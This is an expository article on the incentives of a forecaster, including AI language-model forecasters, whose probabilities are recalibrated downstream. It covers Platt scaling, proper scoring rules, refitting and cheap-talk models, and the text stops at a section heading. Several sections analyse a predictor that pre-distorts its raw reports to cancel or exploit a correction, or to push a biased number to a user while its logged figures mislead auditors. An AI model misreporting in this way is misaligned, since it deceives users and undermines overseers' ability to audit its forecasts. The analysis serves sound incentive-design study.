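# Incentives for a predictor that knows its outputs will be statistically corrected downstream

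## What is a downstream correction, and what is an honest report?

Forecasts often change after they are issued and before anyone acts on them. Any such change is a downstream correction. For example, a statistician may adjust a forecast to remove a known bias, a website may average it with other people's forecasts, or a manager with her own view may set it aside. Forecasters often know that a correction is coming, which can give them a reason to shift their number in advance. This problem belongs to the theory of eliciting probabilities, which grew out of weather forecasting in the 1950s and now also covers AI systems that forecast.

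Suppose a company wants to know whether a supplier will deliver late. A language model estimates the probability at 70%. A program then applies a standard adjustment that moves forecasts away from 50%, which raises the estimate to 81%. The purchasing manager sees only the adjusted number. A late delivery would cost the company $4,000 and a backup order costs $3,000, so she orders the backup whenever the probability is above 75%. She therefore orders it, though she would have waited if she had seen the original 70%.

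The adjustment in this example is a real one. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a forecasting system whose last step is Platt scaling, a correction that works on the log odds of a forecast. The log odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), a scale without upper or lower limit on which 50% sits at zero. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by a constant a and may add another constant b:

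log(q / (1 − q)) = a · log(r / (1 − r)) + b

Here r is the forecast before correction and q is the forecast after it. Alur and colleagues set b to zero and a to √3, about 1.73, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. A forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Multiplying the log odds by 1.73 is the same as raising the odds to the power 1.73, which gives 4.34 to 1, or 81%. The same rule changes 30% to 19% and leaves 50% unchanged.

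### From belief to outcome

The example has a structure that recurs wherever somebody corrects a forecast:

belief p → raw report r → correction g → corrected forecast q → action → outcome

The predictor is the person or AI system that issues the forecast. Its belief p is the probability it would give if it reported its own estimate. Calling this a "belief" implies nothing about whether an AI system has an inner life. The raw report r is the number the predictor issues. The correction g is the rule that turns r into the corrected forecast, q = g(r), which somebody then acts on. In the supplier example, p and r were both 70% and q was 81%. Pre-distortion means shifting r away from p to offset or exploit g.

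Recalibration, or debiasing, removes a consistent error, as the purchasing manager's software did. Someone whose friend always promises to arrive in ten minutes but takes twenty learns to double the figure. According to Alur and colleagues, language models consistently hedge toward 50%, and may give 60% to an event whose true probability is about 85%.

Other corrections combine a report with further forecasts. For example, two neighbours guess what a house will sell for and settle on the midpoint. The corrected number then depends on the other guess, which the predictor may never see. People who average many probability forecasts often then extremize the average, which means moving it further from the starting probability. Platt scaling with a factor above 1 does this when the starting probability is 50%.

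In an override, a decision maker replaces the forecast with her own judgment or combines the two. For example, a baker's software predicts sales of 40 loaves, but she bakes 60 because she knows about a street fair that the software has no data on. An override need not follow a written rule, so the predictor may have to guess how the decision maker will change its forecast.

The AIA Forecaster combines all of these. Ten runs of a language model research the same question separately, and the program averages their forecasts. Another language model, the supervisor, looks for points on which the runs disagree and searches for more evidence. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average only when it rates its own confidence as high. Platt scaling then adjusts the resulting forecast before users see it.

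### Why a predictor would report its belief at all

Honest reporting needs an incentive even where nobody corrects the reports. The best-known incentive is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier noted that meteorologists had been arguing about verification for over half a century, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. His score is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

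Take a predictor with belief p that reports r. By its own lights the event happens with probability p, at a cost of (1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, at a cost of r². The expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on r. The term (r − p)² is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the belief is the best report. At a belief of 70%, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. A report of 81% raises it to about 0.222.

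Many scores that look just as reasonable lack this property. Suppose a predictor that reports probability r earns r points if the event happens and 1 − r points if it does not. If it believes the event is 70% likely, an honest report earns 0.58 points on average, while a report of 100% earns 0.70. Under this rule, the predictor should report 100% whenever its belief is above 50% and 0% whenever its belief is below 50%.

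A payment rule is strictly proper when a predictor can maximize its expected payment only by reporting what it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952 and the name, apparently, to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. They treat scores as rewards to maximize, but most later work treats them as losses to minimize, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out. The Brier score is also a loss. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) justifies insisting on strictly proper rules on the grounds that the probability a forecaster gives should not depend on the particular reward system she works under.

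A forecaster's incentive depends on every step between the reported number and the reward, so a proper score can easily become improper. Atmospheric scientists, for example, often convert a score to a skill score, which measures how much a forecaster improves on a simple reference such as the historical average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this conversion generally makes a proper score improper, although for the Brier score the gain from exploiting it shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

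It also depends on an assumption that the computer scientist John McCarthy made explicit in a 1956 paper: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). McCarthy's paper treated elicitation as a problem of payment. In a later letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that somebody pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that came, and that the first task is to make him reveal what he actually believes. The assumption is safe for weather. The algebra above also relies on it, because p is held fixed while r varies.

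### Calibration, and what a correction can repair

A predictor is calibrated when events to which it gives probability x happen a fraction x of the time. A predictor can be calibrated without being informative. For example, a forecaster who announces the historical frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but tells nobody anything new.

To separate the two qualities, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same reported number. The average Brier score then equals

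miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the reported number and how often the events given that number happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each such group of events and the overall frequency, so it is higher when the predictor better separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the overall frequency, so it depends only on the events.

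Suppose a hedging predictor gives 70% to a hundred events, of which 81 happen, and 30% to another hundred, of which 19 happen. Uncertainty is 0.25, resolution is 0.31² or about 0.096, and miscalibration is 0.11² or about 0.012, so the score is 0.25 − 0.096 + 0.012 = 0.166. Platt scaling with factor √3 changes the reports to 81% and 19%, which reduces miscalibration to almost nothing and lowers the score to 0.154. Resolution stays the same because the correction changes each group's probability without moving any events between them.

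If only 70 of the first hundred events had happened and 30 of the second, the same correction would have added an error of 0.012 to a predictor that had none. A correction that helps one predictor can therefore harm another. Alur and colleagues used Platt scaling on a set of 498 questions and lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) tried Platt scaling on a forecasting system that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no statistically clear gain.

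### Three meanings of honesty

When a predictor's report is corrected before it reaches the user, the report can be "honest" in at least three senses. In the strictest sense, the raw report equals the predictor's belief, r = p. In a looser sense, someone who knows the predictor's code can work out the belief from the report. In the third sense, the number the user receives matches how often events of this sort actually happen.

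In meteorology, Allan Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) draws a related distinction among consistency (the match between a forecaster's judgment and her forecast), quality (the match between forecasts and observations), and value (the benefit to people who use the forecasts to make decisions). Consistency is honesty in the strict sense. Quality, applied to the corrected forecast, is close to the last meaning, and decoding has no counterpart in Murphy's scheme.

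Suppose the predictor in the supplier example is well calibrated, so that 70% of the deliveries it believes are 70% likely to be late do arrive late. It knows that the program will apply the factor √3. If it reports 62%, the program turns this into 70%, and the manager gets the right number. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the predictor's belief by applying the same factor. But the predictor has reported a number it does not believe. The table compares this case with three others, two of which involve a hedging predictor whose 70% events happen 81% of the time.

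| Belief | Real frequency | Raw report | Corrected forecast | Report equals belief? | Decodable? | User gets the right number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 81% | yes | yes | no |
| 70% | 70% | 62% | 70% | no | yes | yes |
| 70% | 81% | 70% | 81% | yes | yes | yes |
| 70% | 81% | 62% | 70% | no | yes | no |

Pre-distortion protects the manager from a bad correction if the predictor is calibrated, but cancels a good correction if the predictor hedges. The predictor may be unable to tell whether it is calibrated or hedging, since it would presumably have removed any bias it could detect.

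An auditor who reads the raw reports, or a colleague who takes the figure from the log before the program has run, will mistake the reported 62% for the predictor's belief. Only someone who knows how the predictor adjusted its report can recover that belief, and for some reports nobody can. For example, a predictor that answers 50% whenever its belief lies between 40% and 60% gives the same report for different beliefs, so no later correction can tell them apart.

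A practical weakness of strict honesty is that outsiders can seldom check it. Brooks and Doswell (1996) wrote that consistency is the only one of Murphy's qualities that forecasters fully control, and that they could not assess it because they had no access to forecasters' judgments. The written reasoning of language models seems to offer such access, though it can be hard to interpret. Alur and colleagues print a passage in which OpenAI's o3 model estimates the probability that the swimmer César Cielo will still hold the world record for 50 metres freestyle. The model derives a better than 99% chance that the record survives any given week, allows for a few special risks, and then lowers its answer from 98% to 97% to hedge against unknowns. It is not obvious which of these figures should count as the model's belief.

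### What decides whether pre-distortion pays

Whether a predictor gains by shifting its report depends on what it knows about the correction, whether its reward depends on the reported or the corrected number, whether the correction adapts, and whether the forecast affects the outcome.

A predictor needs to know what the correction will be to shift its report by the right amount. If it reports 62% because it expects Platt scaling, but somebody has switched the program off, the manager receives the uncorrected 62%. If the correction is an average or an override, the predictor has to estimate what other forecasters or the decision maker will do.

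A predictor given a Brier penalty on its raw report does best by reporting its belief, whatever happens to the number afterwards. If the penalty falls on the corrected forecast, the calibrated predictor in the example does best with 62%. Rewards may also depend on neither number alone. Forecasters who compete to be the most accurate have reason to depart from their true opinion, according to work cited in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. In McCarthy's letter, the client in effect sells the weatherman the business and adds a fair side bet on the weather, so that the weatherman will gather as much information as the client would want. A predictor in that position has a stake in the action, and so in whatever number produces it.

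Corrections adapt through refitting, which means estimating them again from newer reports and outcomes. A shifted report affects one forecast under a fixed rule, but with refitting it also becomes data for the next version of the rule. A predictor that looks ahead therefore has to account for the effect on its later forecasts.

The remaining condition drops McCarthy's assumption. A performative forecast changes the probability of what it predicts. For example, a warning of rising Covid-19 cases can lead a government to impose distancing rules that keep cases down. On a smaller scale, the purchasing manager might see the 81% forecast and telephone the supplier, so that the goods arrive on time.

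## When does a known, fixed correction make distortion pay?

Suppose a predictor cares only about its score and knows exactly how a fixed program will adjust its forecast. Suppose also that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Whether the predictor should shift its forecast then depends on whether the score uses the number it reports or the adjusted one.

If the score uses the raw report, the expected Brier loss is still p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The correction g doesn't affect this loss, so honest reporting remains best, as it does under every strictly proper score.

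If the score uses the corrected forecast, the expected loss becomes

p(1 − p) + (g(r) − p)²

The second term is zero when g(r) = p, so the best report is the inverse report, r = g⁻¹(p), which the correction turns into the belief p.

Platt scaling with factor √3 multiplies the log odds by about 1.73, so a predictor can cancel it by dividing its log odds by the same factor before reporting. A belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Dividing the log odds by √3 means raising the odds to the power 1/√3, or 0.577, which gives 2.23 to 1, or 69%. The correction turns 69% back into 80%, and the expected loss is 0.160, the lowest possible for that belief. The correction would turn an honest report of 80% into 91.7% and raise the expected loss to about 0.174.

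The table shows the same calculation for other beliefs and adds the log score, another strictly proper rule. The log score's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened.

| Belief | Corrected forecast after an honest report | Best report | Extra Brier loss from honesty | Extra log loss from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
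| 60% | 66.9% | 55.8% | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 80% | 91.7% | 69.0% | 0.014 | 0.067 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 84.6% | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| 99% | 99.97% | 93.4% | 0.0001 | 0.024 |

The best report is the same under both scores, but the loss from ignoring the correction depends on the score. Under the Brier score, the loss almost vanishes near certainty, because the predictor's belief of 99% and the corrected forecast of 99.97% are less than a percentage point apart. Under the log score, the loss stays substantial, because the corrected forecast gives the event only about a 1 in 2,900 chance of not happening, while the predictor believes the chance is 1 in 100, and the penalty when it doesn't happen is severe.

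A mismatch between the question and the score can make a well-informed forecaster look worse than an ignorant one. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated forecasters who predict the daily value of a volatile asset. One of them, the statistician, knows the process that generates the values and always gives the true mean. Another, the pessimist, always predicts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist has the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. If the statistician gives the median instead, which is the best report under that score, the error falls to 0.86. Gneiting advises telling forecasters the score in advance, or asking for a specific quantity and using a score that rewards it. A client who asks for a probability and then scores the corrected forecast follows neither recommendation, unless the predictor happens to know the correction.

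### Who gains from the inverse report

The inverse report lets the user see what the predictor believes, which helps her if the belief is sound. Suppose again that a late delivery costs $4,000, but the backup order now costs $3,500, so the purchasing manager should order it only if the chance of a late delivery is above 87.5%. The predictor correctly believes that chance is 80%. If it reports 80%, she sees 91.7% and spends $3,500 on the backup, although waiting would cost her $3,200 on average. If it reports 69%, she sees 80% and waits.

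Anyone who uses the raw number is worse off. A colleague who can get a backup for $3,000 should order it if the event's probability is above 75%. She sees 69% in the log and waits, which costs $3,200 on average because events reported at 69% happen 80% of the time. To an auditor who compares the raw reports with outcomes, the predictor seems to hedge toward 50%, which is the fault the correction is meant to repair. The auditor may conclude that the correction is necessary, even though the predictor hedges because of it.

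Even the user gains from inverse reports only if the correction makes the forecasts worse, and that varies between systems. Alur and colleagues improved their forecasts with the factor √3, and inverse reports would have cancelled that improvement. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same correction to averaged language-model forecasts, and the score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542, a small loss that inverse reports would have prevented.

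The factor's origin helps explain why it does not suit every predictor. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) studied how to combine several experts' forecasts of a quantity such as economic growth. The person combining them knows the historical average but not how far the experts' information overlaps. Each expert lacks some of what the others know, so the plain average of their forecasts stays too close to the historical figure. Neyman and Roughgarden prove a worst-case guarantee for multiplying the distance between the two by a factor that approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. If growth is usually 3% and the forecasts average 1.33%, a factor of √3 moves the estimate to about 0.11%.

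The proof concerns averages of forecasts and their distance from a known starting value, not the log odds of one language model's forecast. Even for averages, Neyman and Roughgarden show that the right factor depends on the experts, and that it is best not to extremize at all if they all have the same information. A predictor that knows the exact factor can therefore still be unsure whether cancelling it would help the user.

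### Composite losses and link functions

Machine learning has a standard theory for scores on transformed reports, though it developed for a different purpose. Many classification models produce a number on a scale without limits, and a fixed function then converts it into a probability. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call the function ψ that takes probabilities to the model's scale a link function. Its inverse ψ⁻¹ takes the model's number v back to a probability. A composite loss applies an ordinary loss ℓ to the converted number:

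ℓ(y, ψ⁻¹(v))

where y is the outcome. If ℓ is strictly proper, the best v for a predictor with belief p is ψ(p). To apply this to corrections, let v be the raw report and ψ⁻¹ the correction g. The best report is then g⁻¹(p), as before. In other words, a score on a transformed report is proper for the transformed belief. Gneiting gives a more general version, which he credits to a 1985 work by Osband. It covers any one-to-one transformation of any quantity that a score can elicit, such as a mean or a median.

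Reid and Williamson also show that, for a smooth and strictly increasing link, the slope of the expected loss is the corrected forecast minus the belief, ψ⁻¹(v) − p, times a nonnegative factor. The expected loss therefore never rises as the corrected forecast moves toward the belief from either side. A predictor that knows nothing about the correction can find the inverse report by repeatedly adjusting its report in whichever direction lowers its expected loss.

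Another of their results would help an auditor. Let λ₁(v) be the penalty for report v when the event happens and λ₀(v) the penalty when it does not. Then

ψ⁻¹(v) = λ₀′(v) / (λ₀′(v) − λ₁′(v))

where the primes denote slopes. In the example, at a report of 69%, the penalty for a non-event rises four times as fast as the penalty for an event falls. The formula gives 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, which is the predictor's belief. An auditor who knows the penalty for each report can thus recover beliefs without ever seeing the correction, provided that the predictor responds only to the penalties.

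A classification model can output a logit of 1.39 for a belief of 80% without misleading anyone, because nobody mistakes 1.39 for a probability. The inverse report of 69%, which the correction maps to 80%, has the same role but looks like an ordinary forecast. Labelling the column in the log as an input to Platt scaling would prevent much of the harm to auditors and colleagues.

The scorer can also apply the distortion on the predictor's behalf. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that under standard technical conditions any score becomes proper if the scorer first replaces each report with the one the predictor would expect to score best if the original were its true belief. With an invertible correction g, this means applying g⁻¹ to the report and then g, so the score in effect uses the raw report.

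### Corrections that cannot be undone

The inverse report exists only if the correction gives different outputs for different reports and some permitted report is corrected to the predictor's belief. Rounding meets neither condition. Suppose a program rounds every forecast to the nearest 10% and the score uses the rounded number. A predictor that believes 84% can report any number between 75% and 85%, and the user will still see 80%. The honest report is still a best report, but not the only one. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) shows that scoring a transformed forecast in this way gives a proper rule, but one that may not be strictly proper unless the transformation is one-to-one. The predictor then has no reason to be careful within each interval, so the raw log becomes less reliable.

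If a predictor is calibrated and its beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, rounding them to the midpoints of equal intervals of width w adds w²/12 to its average Brier score. This loss is about 0.0008 with ten intervals, 0.002 with seven, 0.009 with three and 0.021 with two.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that coarsening forecasts consistently made them less accurate. They used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts by 1,832 people and coarsened the numbers to match common verbal expressions, including the seven categories recommended to US intelligence analysts. Coarsening might have helped by restraining overconfidence, since real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated. They also describe how, before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote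 that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which President Kennedy took to mean favourable odds. He could not recover their estimate from the phrase because it fits many probabilities.

A cap causes a different problem, because pre-distortion can push reports into it. Suppose a company thinks its forecaster is overconfident and halves the log odds of every report, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. Its form accepts only numbers from 1% to 99%. For a calibrated forecaster's belief of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, to survive the correction, she would need to report odds of 361 to 1, or 99.7%. The most she can enter is 99%, which the program turns into 90.9%. She also enters 99% for every other belief above 90.9%, so they all come out as 90.9%.

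| Belief | Honest report | User sees | Best permitted report | User sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | 77% | 99% | 90.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 99% | 90.9% |
| 98% | 98% | 88% | 99% | 90.9% |

Pre-distortion brings each number closer to the predictor's belief, but it also makes the numbers identical, so nobody can tell a 2% risk of failure from an 8% one. Honest reports would have produced figures that were too low but still distinct, and anyone who knew the correction rule could have recovered the beliefs from them.

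Some limits on probabilities are too wide to matter much. For example, the forecasting method in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) restricts probabilities to between 0.0001% and 99.9999% before applying Platt scaling, because log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%.

The forecasting website Metaculus has a milder floor. On questions with a numerical answer, users submit a probability curve over the possible values. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site adds a uniform distribution of height 0.01 to every curve, which prevents extreme log scores. A forecaster who knows this can partly offset the addition, and slightly improve her expected score, by submitting a curve slightly sharper than her belief. She still cannot bring the final curve below 0.01 anywhere, however unlikely she thinks a value is. The FAQ calls the score proper, which is correct for the final curve but not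 for the curve she submits.

### A predictor with a stake in the answer

So far the predictor has wanted the user to receive its belief. Suppose instead that it belongs to a firm that sells backup orders, and wants the purchasing manager to see a number 10 points too high. It aims at p + b, where b is the size of the bias (not the constant in Platt scaling). Its best report is

r = g⁻¹(p + b)

The correction turns this into exactly p + b. Any one-to-one correction with enough range therefore passes the full bias on to the user.

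With the factor √3 again and a belief of 70%, the predictor reports 69% so that the manager sees 80% after correction. She then orders a backup for $3,000, although waiting would cost her $2,800 on average. The raw report is one percentage point from the predictor's belief, so even an auditor who could read the belief directly would find almost nothing wrong with the report.

A fixed correction can remove a bias that was already in the data used to fit it. Suppose the predictor reported 10 points more than it believed for years while nobody corrected its forecasts. A statistician notices that events happen 10 points less often than reported and writes a program that subtracts 10 points from each report. If the predictor continues as before, it reports a belief of 70% as 80%, and the user correctly sees 70%.

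This protection lasts only while the predictor keeps reporting as it did before the correction. Once it learns the new rule, it can report 90%, and the user sees 80% again. The only limit is the 100% maximum. With a belief of 85%, the predictor would need to report 105%, so it reports 100% and the user sees 90%. The statistician could refit the program to the new reports, but then the correction would no longer be fixed.

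A fitted correction also does not cover a stake that arises later or in another field. Even without strategic behaviour, how well a correction works depends on the data used to fit it. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on the benchmark they were testing, leaving out each question in turn, the Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1071. When they fitted it on a different benchmark, the score fell only to 0.1104, about half the improvement. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted a separate correction for each model and each scientific domain. This reduced calibration error, but the paper treats it as a diagnostic test rather than a practical method because it requires known outcomes from the same domain.

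Finer corrections can remove more specific biases. Kevin Murphy tested a version of Platt scaling with a separate constant for each of nine sources of questions, which could remove a bias that affected every forecast for one source. But it would do little about a predictor with a stake in only a few questions. If a predictor adds 10 points to 5 forecasts in every 100, the average bias is half a point. Subtracting half a point from every forecast leaves 9.5 points of bias in those 5 and makes the other 95 half a point too low.

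## What happens when the correction is re-estimated from the reports?

A statistician who suspects that a predictor has adapted to her correction can refit the correction to newer reports and outcomes. Whether refitting removes the distortion depends mostly on the predictor's objective. The simplest case is a predictor whose only objective is to make the corrected forecast accurate.

### Codes that survive refitting

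Suppose a calibrated predictor turns its beliefs into reports using a fixed one-to-one code, so no two beliefs get the same report. For example, it might divide the log odds by √3, which turns a belief of 80% into a report of 69%. After enough forecasts, the statistician finds that events reported at 69% happen 80% of the time, so her new correction turns 69% into 80%. She would have reached the same final number with any other one-to-one code.

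| Belief | Honest report | Log odds divided by √3 | Belief halved | Belief reversed | Forecast after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 31% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 69% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The best correction replaces each report with the probability of the event given that report. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* proves that no other function of the reports has a better average score under a strictly proper rule. With a one-to-one code from beliefs to reports, the events reported at 69% are exactly the events that the predictor believes are 80% likely, so they happen as often as they would if the predictor reported 80%.

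*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example of a loss that refitting the correction cannot repair. An event has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half. A predictor that always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 worse than if it reported 90% and 10% in the respective halves. No correction based on the reports can recover the difference, because the report is the same in both halves. If a predictor instead encodes its probabilities one-to-one, refitting can recover them completely.

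For the same reason, refitting does not make reports honest again. Once the correction has been fitted to the √3 code, the predictor has to keep using that code, because the correction would make an honest report too extreme. Honest reporting is also stable, but so is every other code, and the one that persists depends on where the process began. Suppose a company mistakenly introduces the factor √3 for a predictor that was already calibrated. The predictor cancels it, so √3 fits the data perfectly at the next refit, and the records now support an unnecessary correction.

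A learned correction can even undo a distortion that changes from one forecast to the next, provided it has the right inputs. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, model two AI agents that hold different information and take turns to state a probability. An agent's report can be too bold or too timid, and it can lean toward the other agent's last report s:

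r = ½ + c(p − ½) + λ(s − ½)

The parameter c sets how bold the report is, and λ sets how far it leans toward the other agent's latest report. With c = 0.5 and λ = 0.3, an agent that believes 80% reports 71% if the other agent has just reported 70%, but 59% if the other has just reported 30%. Shi and colleagues prove that, in their model, a correction trained on both agents' reports with a strictly proper loss recovers the 80% in either case. This holds for any λ and any positive c that keep the report between 0% and 100%. A correction that used only the latest report could fail, because the same report can come from different beliefs.

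The correction also has to be flexible enough to learn the code. Platt scaling can undo the √3 code and the reversal because both are straight lines in log odds, but it can't undo the halving, which isn't. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that statisticians often require a correction never to decrease as the report rises, so that it preserves the ranking of the forecasts. Under that restriction, the best fit to reversed reports is a single number for all of them, so the corrected forecasts no longer distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The predictor also has to use the same code throughout. If it switches from honest reports to the √3 code halfway through the year, a report of 69% stands for a belief of 69% in spring and 80% in autumn, and a correction fitted to the whole year will turn that report into a number between the two.

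### A predictor that wants a different number

Now suppose the predictor wants the corrected forecast, q, to exceed its belief, p, by a bias b. A probability would soon reach 100%, so this example uses a cost forecast, which has no upper limit. A department predicts what a project will cost, and the finance office corrects the figure and uses it as the budget. The department believes the project will cost $2.0 million, and its beliefs are right on average. It wants the budget to be $0.1 million more than it believes the project will cost, so its loss is (q − p − b)², with b = 0.1.

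At first there is no correction, and the department reports $2.1 million. The finance office compares past reports with final costs, finds that the reports were $0.1 million too high on average, and starts to subtract that amount. The department then reports $2.2 million, which leaves $2.1 million after correction. The next refit subtracts $0.2 million, and the report rises to $2.3 million. If the correction subtracts d, the department reports p + b + d, and the next refit raises d by b. The correction never settles, because a stable one would need d to equal d + b. After each refit, the budget is right until the department adjusts its reports, and then it is $0.1 million too high again.

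The same escalation can start even if the predictor doesn't want to mislead anyone. Suppose the hedging predictor, whose 70% events happen 81% of the time, trusts its own beliefs and wants the user to see them. The statistician fits a factor of √3, or 1.73, and the predictor reports 62% so that the corrected forecast will be 70%. The events still happen 81% of the time, so the next refit raises the factor to 3, and the predictor lowers its report to 57%. After another round, the factor is 5.2 and the report is 54%. The reports drift toward 50% although both sides want an accurate forecast. The drift would end if the predictor learned from the outcomes that its 70% should have been 81%.

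### Cheap talk

A biased predictor's reports can still be informative if they are coarse enough. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who has information that a receiver needs, but whose interests differ from the receiver's. Economists call this cheap talk when the sender's payoff does not depend directly on which message it sends. The paper proves that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

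Suppose the firm that sells backup orders wants the purchasing manager to see a probability 10 points above its own belief, its beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and both sides have squared losses. Each interval must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 40 points. That leaves room for only two intervals, 0% to 30% and 30% to 100%. The manager treats a low report as 15% and a high report as 65%, the midpoints. If the firm's belief is exactly 30%, it would like her to see 40%, which is 25 points from both. If its belief is 25%, it would like her to see 35%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so it gives the low report. The arrangement is stable because the firm can't exaggerate slightly. Switching reports would move her estimate by 50 points, which is too far for most beliefs.

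The manager loses precision. Her average squared distance from the firm's belief is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she received no report and zero if she could observe the belief directly. With a bias of 1 point, at most seven intervals are possible. With a bias of 25 points or more, the firm's reports give her no information. The firm is also worse off. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns the truth.

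### A cost of misreporting

Misreporting is rarely free. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists penalties after random audits, the time it takes to falsify figures, and people's dislike of lying. Suppose the department that forecasts project costs pays a cost that grows with the square of its exaggeration. Its loss becomes

(q − p − b)² + k(r − p)²

where k sets how costly misreporting is. If the correction subtracts d, the department does best to inflate its report by (b + d)/(1 + k). The next refit sets d equal to that inflation, and the department responds again. With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the inflation goes from 0.067 to 0.111 to 0.141 and settles at b/k, which is 0.2. The department reports $2.2 million for a project that it expects to cost $2.0 million, the finance office subtracts $0.2 million, and the budget is right.

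The exaggeration gains the department nothing. The department loses b² = 0.01 because the budget is smaller than it would like, and another 0.02 from misreporting. It would lose the same 0.01 if everyone were honest. Reporting $2.0 million would avoid the 0.02, but the finance office would still subtract $0.2 million, leaving a budget of $1.8 million and raising the department's total loss to 0.09.

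A weaker penalty leaves the department worse off. Its loss from misreporting at the resting point is b²/k, so halving k to 0.25 doubles the inflation to 0.4 and the loss to 0.04. As k approaches zero, the inflation grows without limit, as it did when misreporting carried no penalty.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, solve the same problem without assuming that the reader subtracts a constant. When the quantity has no upper limit, they find an equilibrium in which a reader who knows how reports are inflated can work out the sender's belief exactly. If the quantity can't fall below zero, a sender who believes it is zero reports honestly, since the reader can't infer anything lower. Inflation rises with the sender's belief toward b/k. With the numbers above, it reaches 0.19 when a project's expected cost is only $0.41 million.

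Cheap talk and costly talk therefore fail in different ways. In cheap talk, the average report is unbiased once the reader has interpreted it, but information is lost. When misreporting is penalized and reports have no upper limit, the information survives, but the sender incurs a penalty for exaggerating without deceiving any reader who knows how to interpret the reports.

### Readers who take the number at face value

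Some readers do not know the code. Kartik and colleagues show that their presence can also stop the escalation, even if lying costs nothing. Suppose a stock analyst publishes a valuation and cares about how the market responds on average. A share α of investors believe whatever they read, and the rest work out what the analyst really thinks. With squared losses, the analyst wants the average response to equal p + b, so

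α·r + (1 − α)·p = p + b

which gives r = p + b/α. With b = 0.1 and a quarter of investors credulous, the analyst adds 0.4. The credulous investors end up 0.4 too high and the others are exactly right. The average is 0.1 too high, which is what the analyst wanted. Further inflation would overshoot, because nothing offsets its effect on the credulous investors.

Under the formula, each credulous reader is deceived more when there are fewer of them, so educating most of the audience leaves the rest worse off. If only 5% of investors are credulous, for example, the analyst has to add 2.0 to move the average by the same 0.1.

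If there is only one reader, who is credulous with probability α, Kartik and colleagues find an equilibrium with the same message, p + b/α, but now the sender dislikes the result. A sophisticated reader responds with p, which is too low for the sender, and a credulous one responds with p + 0.4, which is too high. The sender doesn't inflate further because a credulous reader would then overshoot by more. The sender's expected loss is b²(1/α − 1), or 0.03 in the example, and would be smaller if the reader were more likely to be credulous.

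In a forecasting system, a regularly refitted correction corresponds to the sophisticated reader, and a colleague who copies the raw figure from the log corresponds to the credulous one. Well-calibrated corrected forecasts are no evidence that the colleague isn't being misled. Kartik and colleagues draw a similar lesson for financial regulation. If every investor saw through the analysts, conflicts of interest would only destroy information, and banks would want to separate research from investment banking voluntarily. But when some investors are credulous, banks can profit from the conflict, which gives regulators a reason to require the separation.

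### Why a ceiling brings back pooling

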